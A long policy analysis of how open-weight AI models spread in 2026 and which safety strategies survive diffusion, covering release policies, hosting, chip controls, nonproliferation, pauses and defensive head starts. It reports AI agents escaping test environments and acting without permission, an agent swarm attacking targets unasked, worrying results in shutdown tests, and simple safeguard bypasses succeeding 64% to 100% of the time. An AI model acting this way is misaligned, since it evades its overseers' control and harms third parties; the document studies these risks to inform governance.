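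The policy does require a broader assessment of risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will record how much a release adds to existing risk, both by itself and in combination with other releases. The combined measure could detect a series of releases that each add little risk but together become dangerous. Its value depends on whether DeepSeek would ever hold back an L1 model because of it.

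Concordia AI found that the dangerous capabilities of V4 Pro 0813, DeepSeek's August model, were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area it tested. The model would therefore probably have been in L1 in every area and not have needed the committee's approval. The strictest rules will matter only if DeepSeek catches up with its rivals in at least one risk area.

### Who checks, and who can stop a release?

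Some AI developers consult outside experts, as the community lab Genspace did, but keep the final decision for themselves.

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy also separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases. This should make it harder for a product team to approve its own work, but everyone on the committee still works for a company that benefits from publishing popular models.

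Concordia AI's evaluation was more independent. DeepSeek paid for it but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. The evaluation appeared in late November, about three months after the version it tested, so it couldn't have prevented that version's release. Concordia AI also co-wrote the risk framework from which DeepSeek's policy takes some of its red lines, so it is well qualified to test models against those lines but less likely to question where they are drawn.

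Developers have said little about what happens when a model fails. DeepSeek has said the most. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may pause the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous ability. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, starting with vetted defenders and researchers, then offering the public monitored access before it publishes weights. It says these stages need not end in publication, but hasn't yet set out what evidence would justify moving to the next one or what would stop a release.

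Thinking Machines released Inkling without a monitored public stage. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were available when the company introduced the model, 16 days before it published its staged approach. This was defensible because Inkling was behind the frontier and the outside tests came first, but the company has not yet had to apply the approach to a model that it badly wants to publish and perhaps shouldn't.

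### If another developer publishes anyway

People can download a dangerous ability as soon as any one developer publishes it. If developer i first has the ability on date tᵢ and waits dᵢ days to publish, the public gets it on the earliest of the resulting dates:

date of public availability = min(t₁ + d₁, t₂ + d₂, …, tₙ + dₙ)

A developer that delays a release therefore keeps a capability from the public only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for cyber ability until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 68 days after GLM-5.3 came out. If Z.ai had never released the weights, people would probably have waited about ten weeks longer for a downloadable model that good at attacking computers. Defenders could have used that time to repair software.

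Withholding GLM-5.3's weights would not have limited the general ability available to the public. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3, which was already public, for first place among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's general index. One developer's restraint matters most when that developer has a clear lead.

A longer delay would require all the leading open-weight developers to agree. They are few enough to meet in one room, as biologists did at Asilomar, but they compete for customers, which those biologists mostly did not. A developer that kept its promise would risk losing customers to one that didn't. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how widely Chinese companies have adopted open weights. China's government could probably impose an agreement on them, but Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*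 that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control.

### What hosting companies can do

Hugging Face can remove a model, close an account or let developers require users to request access. In 2022 it blocked downloads of a language model trained on posts from 4chan, a website known for racist and abusive content. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. A hosting site can therefore enforce rules, and the businesses it depends on can push it to adopt them.

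A ban affects a user much less than expulsion from a community lab would, because the user keeps every file already on their computer. Supervising users individually is also impractical because there are so many downloads. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face showed about 410,000 in a month, though that figure can include repeated and automated downloads, so it isn't a count of users. The page also listed 37 compressed versions and three that users had trained further.

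Companies that run models for customers have more control, especially over the largest models. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, which would take seven top gaming cards. Most hobbyists who want the model will have to rent access, so they will depend on a hosting company's processors much as members of a community lab depend on its equipment.

Z.ai's licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service to others, IT之家 reports. That covers the largest cloud companies but exempts smaller hosts, where customers would be most likely to go if the large companies refused them. Hosts could agree on common rules for checking customers, but the rules would be easy to avoid unless companies that rent out bare processors adopted them too.

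### What users share with each other

Hobbyists who run AI models share compressed versions, setup advice and warnings about faulty files. Few of their norms concern what a person should do with a capable model. In part of the community, sharing versions with the safeguards removed, often labelled "uncensored", is normal. There is no reliable data on how many people use these versions or what they use them for.

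Many users of uncensored models don't want to harm anyone. A closed model may refuse to discuss violence in a novel or to explain a piece of malicious software to the person trying to remove it. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, guardrails prevented the leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2. People who share uncensored versions can reasonably see themselves as fixing a tool that refuses its owner's legitimate requests.

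Self-governance is harder in part of the open-weight AI community because members thank people who remove safeguards, whereas DIY biologists who ignored safety rules risked their reputations.

Norms about safeguards also matter less when a model has few safeguards. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks that could serve both good and harmful ends. It refused none of them, so a hobbyist would not have had to remove any safeguards to use it for those tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

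### The case for openness

People who publish weights argue that openness makes AI safer and fairer. They don't usually see it as a risk they accept for profit. Thinking Machines points out that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that open weights let others inspect and change them. DeepSeek likewise says outsiders can examine and verify how an open model behaves.

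Researchers have also learned things from open weights that they couldn't have learned from an online service. Thinking Machines cites researchers who studied weights directly and found that a model's refusals can be shallow. Anyone who relies on refusals for safety needs to know this, including developers of closed models.

Open-weight models help defenders too. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. DeepSeek argues that society depends less on any single system when people can adapt defences for themselves. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. He seems right about organisations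 that are slow to update their software, which are also the ones most in need of protection.

Finally, nobody can cut off a model that runs on its user's own machine. In June 2026, by contrast, a government order made Anthropic switch off two models for everyone. A hospital or a small country might accept a weaker model to keep its data at home and to be sure that no foreign company or government could take the model away. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, the skill of training and running AI could become concentrated in a few companies.

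Most of these benefits don't require publishing the weights to everyone. Vetted researchers can study weights under supervision, and defenders can get early access, as in Thinking Machines' staged release. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model entirely through its online service. Independence from the supplier does require publishing the weights, because a supplier that can monitor users and withdraw the model can also cut them off. Independence is therefore the strongest argument for full release, and the hardest to reconcile with any control after publication.

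### Would DIY biology's advantages carry over?

Shared labs were the most important advantage DIY biologists had in governing themselves. An AI hobbyist can work alone and unnoticed on a computer bought for other purposes. Rented processors partly replace the shared lab as a check on people using the largest models, but that check weakens each time a smaller model reaches the same ability.

Biologists also kept needing new supplies, which other people could check, but a model file doesn't run out. Someone who has the file needs only electricity and a working computer to run it, and neither the power company nor the graphics card seller can tell whether they are using the computer for an attack or a video game.

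The movement was also small enough for reputation to matter. The same is true of open-weight developers today. A handful of companies publish the most capable models, they know each other's work, and their reputations affect whether customers and governments trust them. Users are too numerous, and too often anonymous, for reputation to matter.

DIY biologists could safely take nine years to get from vague codes to a detailed handbook. AI rules that took years to write would be out of date long before they were finished. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August, and the score on ExploitBench rose from 24% to 54% between the two models. Trained biologists could also usually recognise a hazard before an experiment began, whereas Z.ai, despite its expertise, was surprised by how quickly its own model's cyber ability grew.

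Community labs avoided many difficult decisions by keeping dangerous organisms out of the building. The nearest equivalent in AI is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by removing certain material from its training data, so that users have no safeguard to strip away. Thinking Machines considers this promising but unproven, because a model that reasons well may infer what its developer left out. The approach also seems better suited to specialised biology than to cybersecurity, where finding flaws takes skills close to those of ordinary programming.

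Finally, DIY biologists could leave the worst cases to the law. Police can also act against people who use AI to break into computers, since that is a crime whatever tool the attacker uses. But American law also makes it a crime to keep certain pathogens without registration, so the authorities can act before anyone gets hurt. An American hobbyist, by contrast, can legally keep a copy of GLM-5.3 without telling anyone.

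## Which AI safety strategies need developers to be few, and do they survive diffusion?

Most AI safety strategies depend on some resource or capability staying limited to a few people or organizations. The five in the table below still work to some extent on models that only a handful of well-funded developers can build. None of them can withdraw a capability once people have downloaded a model that has it, though some can delay the next capability.

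| Strategy | What has to stay in few hands |
|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks and safeguards on hosted models | Access to the dangerous ability |
| Rules and pledges for named firms | The development of capable models |
| Control of advanced chips and large data centres | Computing power |
| Nonproliferation | The weights |
| Agreed limits or a pause | The decision to build something more capable |

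### How risk grows with the number of holders

The basic argument for keeping developers few is arithmetical. Suppose that n people or organisations hold a dangerous capability and that each has the same probability p of causing a disaster with it. Suppose also that these risks are independent, so that one holder's luck tells us nothing about another's. Then:

P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

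With p at 1%, the result depends heavily on n:

| Holders | Probability of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A disaster becomes more likely than not at 69 holders. For 1,000 holders to be as safe as five, each would have to be about 200 times less likely to cause one.

In practice, risks vary between holders and are correlated, partly because many holders run copies of the same AI model file. Suppose each holder's 1% risk comes entirely from a hidden flaw that is either in every copy or in none. The probability of a disaster is then 1% whether there are five holders or a thousand. But if the flaw exists, every copy fails, so the average number of failures among 1,000 holders is still ten, as it would be if the risks were independent. Disasters are therefore less likely when holders share a flaw, but larger when they happen. Accidents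 also affect later risks, because after a first serious one, companies and governments would presumably tighten their precautions, which would lower the risk from everyone else.

Most people who download a model want help with code or a story. If 990 of 1,000 holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and the other ten each have a 1% chance, the total risk is about 10%, almost all of it from those ten. The risk therefore depends mostly on how many holders are both capable and either reckless or malicious. Diffusion still raises that number, because nobody screens the people who download a model.

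In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, p. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. That is a good reason not to treat p as a constant, but a careful company can directly lower only its own p. It has much less influence over someone who has downloaded a rival's model.

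A lag changes the result because defenders can lower p, the risk from each holder, while few people have the capability. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve p every six months, and that the capability then reaches 1,000 equally risky people at once.

| Lag before the capability spreads | Risk from each holder | Probability of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99.996% |
| 6 months | 0.5% | 99.3% |
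| 1 year | 0.25% | 92% |
| 2 years | 0.06% | 46% |
| 3 years | 0.016% | 14% |
| 5 years | 0.001% | 1% |

In this case, a six-month lag does almost nothing, but a three-year lag helps a great deal. The six-month lag helps more if only ten of the holders are dangerous, because it then cuts the total risk from about 10% to 5%. A few months' delay is therefore more useful when few people would misuse a capability than when so many would that one of them is almost certain to succeed.

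### Safeguards inside companies

A company safety framework is a policy that describes dangerous levels of ability, such as being able to give serious help with a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. For a hosted model, the safeguards include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, identity checks and account closures. They work because every request passes through machines the company controls.

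Restricting access to a model protects the public only while attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. By November 2026, a downloadable model had very probably matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. After that, closing an attacker's Anthropic account did much less to hinder them.

Diffusion can also weaken the frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable for a single company, because a safeguard that attackers can avoid by using the rival's system mainly inconveniences honest customers. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer influences the standard for all of them.

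Amodei's answer is what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which responsible companies push others to improve by competing with them for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says rivals then take much more interest in it. There are signs that such norms can reach open-weight developers. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of testing, and DeepSeek now has conditions for publishing weights, although both may have had other reasons. This pressure doesn't reach hobbyists, who don't compete for staff or customers.

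Company safeguards are most useful on the newest models, for which attackers have no substitute. Once a downloadable model has the same ability, those safeguards mainly stop people who won't bother to look for it. That still prevents some harm, particularly from fraud and other abuses that depend on large numbers of people.

### Rules for named firms

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has four layers of checks, according to Mascellino. Each company should control and monitor its frontier models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

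In December the companies agreed on deadlines for these steps. Each is to hire its auditor by the end of the month, form its internal team, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

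Even a legally binding version of the Accord would leave large gaps. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Amazon makes Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, so the Accord doesn't cover Amazon or the Chinese companies whose models rank above Ergo. Publishing weights limits the Accord even for companies that signed. If Meta or Nvidia releases a model's weights, its board can review that decision beforehand, but its monitoring team can't see what people do with the model on their own machines.

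The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese companies. Its strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test such models, order a developer to withdraw one from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless their models pose systemic risk.

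An order to withdraw an open-weight model doesn't remove the copies that people already have. The Act also exempts individuals from its duties for users when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as most hobbyists do.

The threshold of 10^25 operations will also cover fewer capable models over time. Pilz and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed ability every nine months. If that rate applies here, in about two and a half years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with a tenth of the computation. The Commission can add smaller models to the list, but only after it learns about them.

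Supporters of such rules can reply that the law needs to reach only the companies that create models, because hobbyists depend on those companies for new ones. A duty to test before publication applies while the developer still has the only copy of the weights. A commentary in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but arguing that their developers, like everyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

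This reply is convincing if the rules cover every developer that might publish. The Accord's rules don't cover them all, while the AI Act's do on paper, though a fine is a much weaker threat to a company with no business in Europe. Rules for named firms can influence which abilities become public next, but they do almost nothing about the models hobbyists already have.

### Chips and data centres

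In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would supplement the visits. Software built into the chips could also report their location. These measures are meant to catch, for example, a company in Singapore that buys chips legally and secretly sends them to China.

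Chips suit this kind of control much better than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also find a correlation of over 95% between the computation developers use to train a model and its results on standard benchmarks. They conclude that limiting chips substantially limits what terrorists and small hostile states can do.

That conclusion holds for groups that have to train their own models. But the correlation is with the chips used to train a model, and anyone who downloads the weights benefits from those chips without owning them. Running a model often takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with 32 billion weights fits on one gaming card, and a licensing system that covered gaming cards would have to track millions of ordinary buyers. American officials faced the same difficulty with their old limits on exported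 computers, and raised those limits 27-fold in six years.

Chip controls still affect how much someone can do with a downloaded model. A gaming card can run a small model for one attacker, but an operation with thousands of capable agents needs a lot of computing power. A large cloud company might notice such a customer. Controls may also slow the developers who publish weights and delay the next model hobbyists get.

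It is uncertain how much the controls slow Chinese developers. A commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. The short lag of Chinese models gives the commentary some support, but nobody knows how short the lag would be without the controls. Ho expects limited chip supplies to keep Chinese developers from catching up for two or three years, which suggests that the controls do have an effect.

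Of the five strategies, chip control is probably the most durable at the frontier, because the leading developers keep needing more chips. It does very little against misuse of a small model that people can already download. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that AI development may one day need fewer computing resources, and suggest that AI systems could then help with inspections. A government would still need to know which computers to inspect.

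### Keeping weights from spreading

Nonproliferation covers protecting closed weights from theft, restricting exports and limiting open release. Protection from theft is the least controversial. A thief who published a stolen frontier model would cut the lag to zero. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Good security preserves the existing lag, but it can't stop another developer from building and publishing its own model.

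Export controls can also work before publication, as they did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Plausible chokepoints include chips, large hosting companies and the accounts that followers use for distillation.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights. A licence for a file that anyone can download would have been hard to enforce. The next administration dropped the rule. A commentary in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

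American lawmakers have become more worried about foreign models. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they looked at where the models came from, how developers trained them and whether the training involved unauthorised distillation. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

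In the full report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee describe how hard such models are to trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The chairmen compare this with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress eventually paid $5 billion to help remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, but officials could at least locate a radio on a tower. Hobbyists are much harder to track than big companies with legal departments.

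The chairmen also write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Part of their evidence is Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, so the lag has changed little. The chairmen have a stronger case against the word "safely", because a six-month lag gives little protection if the model from six months ago was too dangerous to release. They add that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

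Their first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. They complain that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model, so following their advice would probably put more capable weights on the internet. This makes sense if the main danger is dependence on China, but it doesn't help if the danger is that anyone can download dangerous capabilities. According to another commentary in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would merely steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

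The US government has considered going further, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to a second Lawfare commentary. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia and Meta also signed the Accord, so two of the six companies that promised stricter internal controls oppose broad limits on release.

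Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare, which suggests that nonproliferation doesn't have to be perfect. But a model is harder to contain than enriched uranium because it can be copied, so one publisher can supply the whole world. Nonproliferation of AI is therefore realistic only for abilities that no developer has yet published, which rules out those of GLM-5.3 and earlier models, and only if the Chinese government or Chinese developers take part.

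### Agreed limits and pauses

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

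perplexity = e^(−average of ln q)

Here q is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2, so lower perplexity is better.

Such a limit could miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Under a limit on the base model's perplexity, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would have counted as equal, because they differ only in post-training. Constantin also notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

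Agreements among companies depend on having few parties, because each must believe that the others will comply. Diffusion adds parties and shortens the time that any one group can afford to wait. If a developer leads by L months and stops for T months while its followers continue at their old pace, then:

lead afterwards = L − T

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks could use up roughly a fifth to a third of a four-to-seven-month lead. A year-long pause would leave the followers five to eight months ahead. This second estimate is too pessimistic if the followers rely on the leader's models for distillation and ideas, because they would also slow down once they caught up.

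Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. That is longer than the lead over open-weight developers, so the American companies probably can't gain that time by themselves. The essay does call for coordination with China, while the later one dismisses a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

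Anthropic's own commitment is much smaller. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait, which could grow longer over time, before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that the crucial stretch of AI improving AI takes six more generations of Claude, in which case six 14-day waits would delay the whole process by 84 days.

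Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium could last, because rival states want the abilities it would forbid and cannot reliably check each other. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. That also requires few developers, because a state can threaten a large data centre whose location it knows. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the threats lose much of their value if extremists acquire large numbers of chips.

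Outside evaluators could partly solve the problem of checking whether companies keep to agreed limits. Amodei wants them to work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and Anthropic has begun doing this. Only a few organisations can train a frontier model, so a few teams of evaluators could cover them all. Agreed limits could therefore work at the frontier if the Chinese developers joined, but a single capable developer outside the agreement could end it. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost", and each company will have to weigh that disadvantage whenever it considers a pause.

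### Misuse

Misuse usually becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because a criminal only needs a model that is good enough for the target. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source AI tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were well behind the frontier in cyber ability that year.

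The five strategies can do little about such an attack once the model is available for download. Account bans, auditors and chip licences might delay the first open-weight model with a given ability by roughly the four to seven months that testers measured in 2026. For misuse, then, few-developer strategies only give defenders more time, and their value depends on how defenders use it.

These strategies can still help after capabilities spread. Some attacks may need more computing power than an amateur can obtain unnoticed, and most people tempted to misuse a model won't go to much trouble. Some dangerous abilities, particularly in biology, may not yet be in any published open-weight model. A few months' head start may help defenders very little against a biological weapon, so preventing publication matters much more in biology than in cybersecurity.

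### Loss of control

The case for having few developers is stronger when the risk is loss of control. Amodei's two main worries both concern the newest systems. One is that leading companies are using AI to build better AI, which could advance faster than people can understand the results. The other is the 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

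Strategies that depend on there being few developers could contain such a disaster if only the newest systems can cause it, but not if a fixed level of ability is enough. By Amodei's estimate, a dangerous swarm would become possible at the frontier between March and September 2027. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, so a comparable one would arrive between July 2027 and April 2028.

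Known incidents are weak evidence that only the newest systems are dangerous. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models got out of test environments or reached outside systems without permission. These companies run enormous numbers of agents and have staff who investigate and report accidents, while a hobbyist whose agent got into somebody else's computer might never notice.

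Models behind the frontier also show some worrying tendencies, as DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 did in Concordia AI's shutdown tests, but the leading models can do more damage. How much damage a model can do depends on how well defended the rest of the world is, as with misuse, so a rogue agent strong enough to spread across today's internet will probably not stay confined to a few companies.

Runaway self-improvement is different because a developer that wants AI to produce better AI needs computing power for thousands of experiments and for training the resulting models. Hobbyists don't have that, and the leaders' budgets are growing much faster than anyone else's. Chip controls, embedded evaluators and agreed limits could therefore keep working against runaway self-improvement for years, even if they fail to contain rogue agents of a fixed strength. This would change if someone found a way to make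 large improvements with little computation.

Defenders would also have better tools if the frontier stayed concentrated. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best protection against carelessly built ones. A company with a stronger model might stop a weaker rogue system, as long as it still controlled its own model.

### Power in few hands

Keeping developers few gives them a great deal of power. They could favour their own interests, exclude competitors, or help a government watch and control its citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could impose its terms on the world, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime very hard to remove. They favour strict nonproliferation but reject a single American project to build superintelligence, partly because China would try to stop it.

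Some of the companies concerned accept part of this objection. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the day Altman and Brockman made their proposal, says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". But agreed limits require competitors to cooperate. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from jointly deciding how fast anyone may improve a product.

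The Accord shows how easily regulated companies can end up writing their own rules. According to Stan's account of news reports, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the Accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. This may be hard to avoid, since few outsiders have the expertise to write such rules, but it gives smaller developers and the public good reason to ask whom the rules protect.

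People outside the rich countries are among those with the most to lose. The Just Security commentary on open-weight development points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. Open weights let them adapt a model to their own languages and laws.

However, publishing weights is a weaker check on power than it may appear. Users gain independence, but the developers with the largest budgets still have the newest models and the data centres to run many copies of them, so a hobbyist with an older model can't match those companies. If the worry is what the leading companies might do with their lead, auditors, courts and elected governments are a more direct remedy than giving everyone an older model.

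The objection also affects the arithmetic for few holders. If five holders each pose a 1% risk, the total risk is about 5%. But the power that comes with scarcity could make each holder more tempted to abuse it or harder to stop. If that raised the risk from each to 5%, the total would be about 23%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a plan that keeps developers few has to count this danger as well as the one from amateurs.

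That favours rules that any competent developer can meet over rules that fix who may build AI. A duty to test models before publishing their weights allows new companies and open-weight models that pass. A licence available to only five companies would be easier to enforce, but it would make a company that abused its position much harder to replace.

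## Can the time before a capability spreads be used to prepare?

Defenders can use this time, and in 2026 software makers used some of it well, repairing flaws at record speed while the models best at attacking software were still closed. But many organisations install repairs slowly, and a downloadable model can now turn some published repairs into working attacks within two days. In biology, despite decades of warning, American law in late 2025 still didn't require every company that sells made-to-order DNA to check its orders.

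### From a lag to a buffer

Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists or criminals cause mass harm, but doubts that governments can keep dangerous models from them indefinitely. The alternative is to make use of the "adaptation buffer", Toner's name for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The argument has five steps:

1. Leading developers will build models with dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid.
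2. Matching any given ability gets cheaper over time, so it will eventually reach people who want to misuse it.
3. Preventing this indefinitely would mean watching more and more people, with less and less success.
4. The spread takes time, and the leading models show in advance what attackers will soon be able to do.
5. Governments and companies should use that time to build defences, so that the ability does less damage when it arrives.

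To illustrate the third step, Toner imagines that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

A buffer can be longer than the lag, because it starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it:

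buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders can clearly foresee the capability

Developers can lengthen the time available to prepare by delaying open release, which Toner supports as a limited form of nonproliferation. Researchers can also lengthen it by getting better at forecasting, for example by running trials of how much a model helps beginners.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. It divides the measures into those that avoid harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. When a hospital faces cyberattacks, for example, criminal penalties may deter some attackers, updated software may stop others, and backups let doctors keep working if an attack succeeds.

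Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that nonproliferation can make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to hold powerful models, a failure or theft at one of them does more damage, and fewer people can work on defence. They also expect AI to take decades to change the economy, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. This slow adoption could also delay defences. A hospital may take years to approve and install an AI security tool, while criminals can start using AI without waiting for approval.

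Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Measurements support the claim that capabilities spread, but the delay has since been even shorter. Models that run on gaming cards have trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and the best downloadable models have trailed it by about 4 to 7 months. The argument for using this time to prepare therefore depends mostly on whether defenders can do enough in so few months.

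### A head start for software makers

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time to prepare before similar capabilities spread. Selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. One of them was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, a 14-fold increase in the monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and better ways of using them.

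The head start lasted less than five months. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks. Its safeguards did little to extend the head start, since simple attempts to bypass them succeeded 64% to 100% of the time in Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has written a fix, called a patch, and users have installed it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how long organisations took to install patches for critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to a US government list. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of these flaws, and about 8% were still unpatched after a year.

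| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models in cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Repairing half of the listed critical flaws | About 55 days |
| Repairing the slowest 8% | More than a year |
| Mozilla's usual wait before it publishes detailed bug reports | Several months |
| GLM-5.3 turning Firefox patches into a working attack | 12–48 hours |

If defenders find a flaw in the first month of a buffer and release a patch by the end of the second, organisations have two to five months to install it before a comparable open-weight model appears. At the speed Verizon measured, at least half of the repairs would be in place by then, but many would not. Organisations may have become faster since 2024, but they had particular reason to fix the flaws on the list quickly, so other flaws may take longer.

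### When a patch helps the attacker

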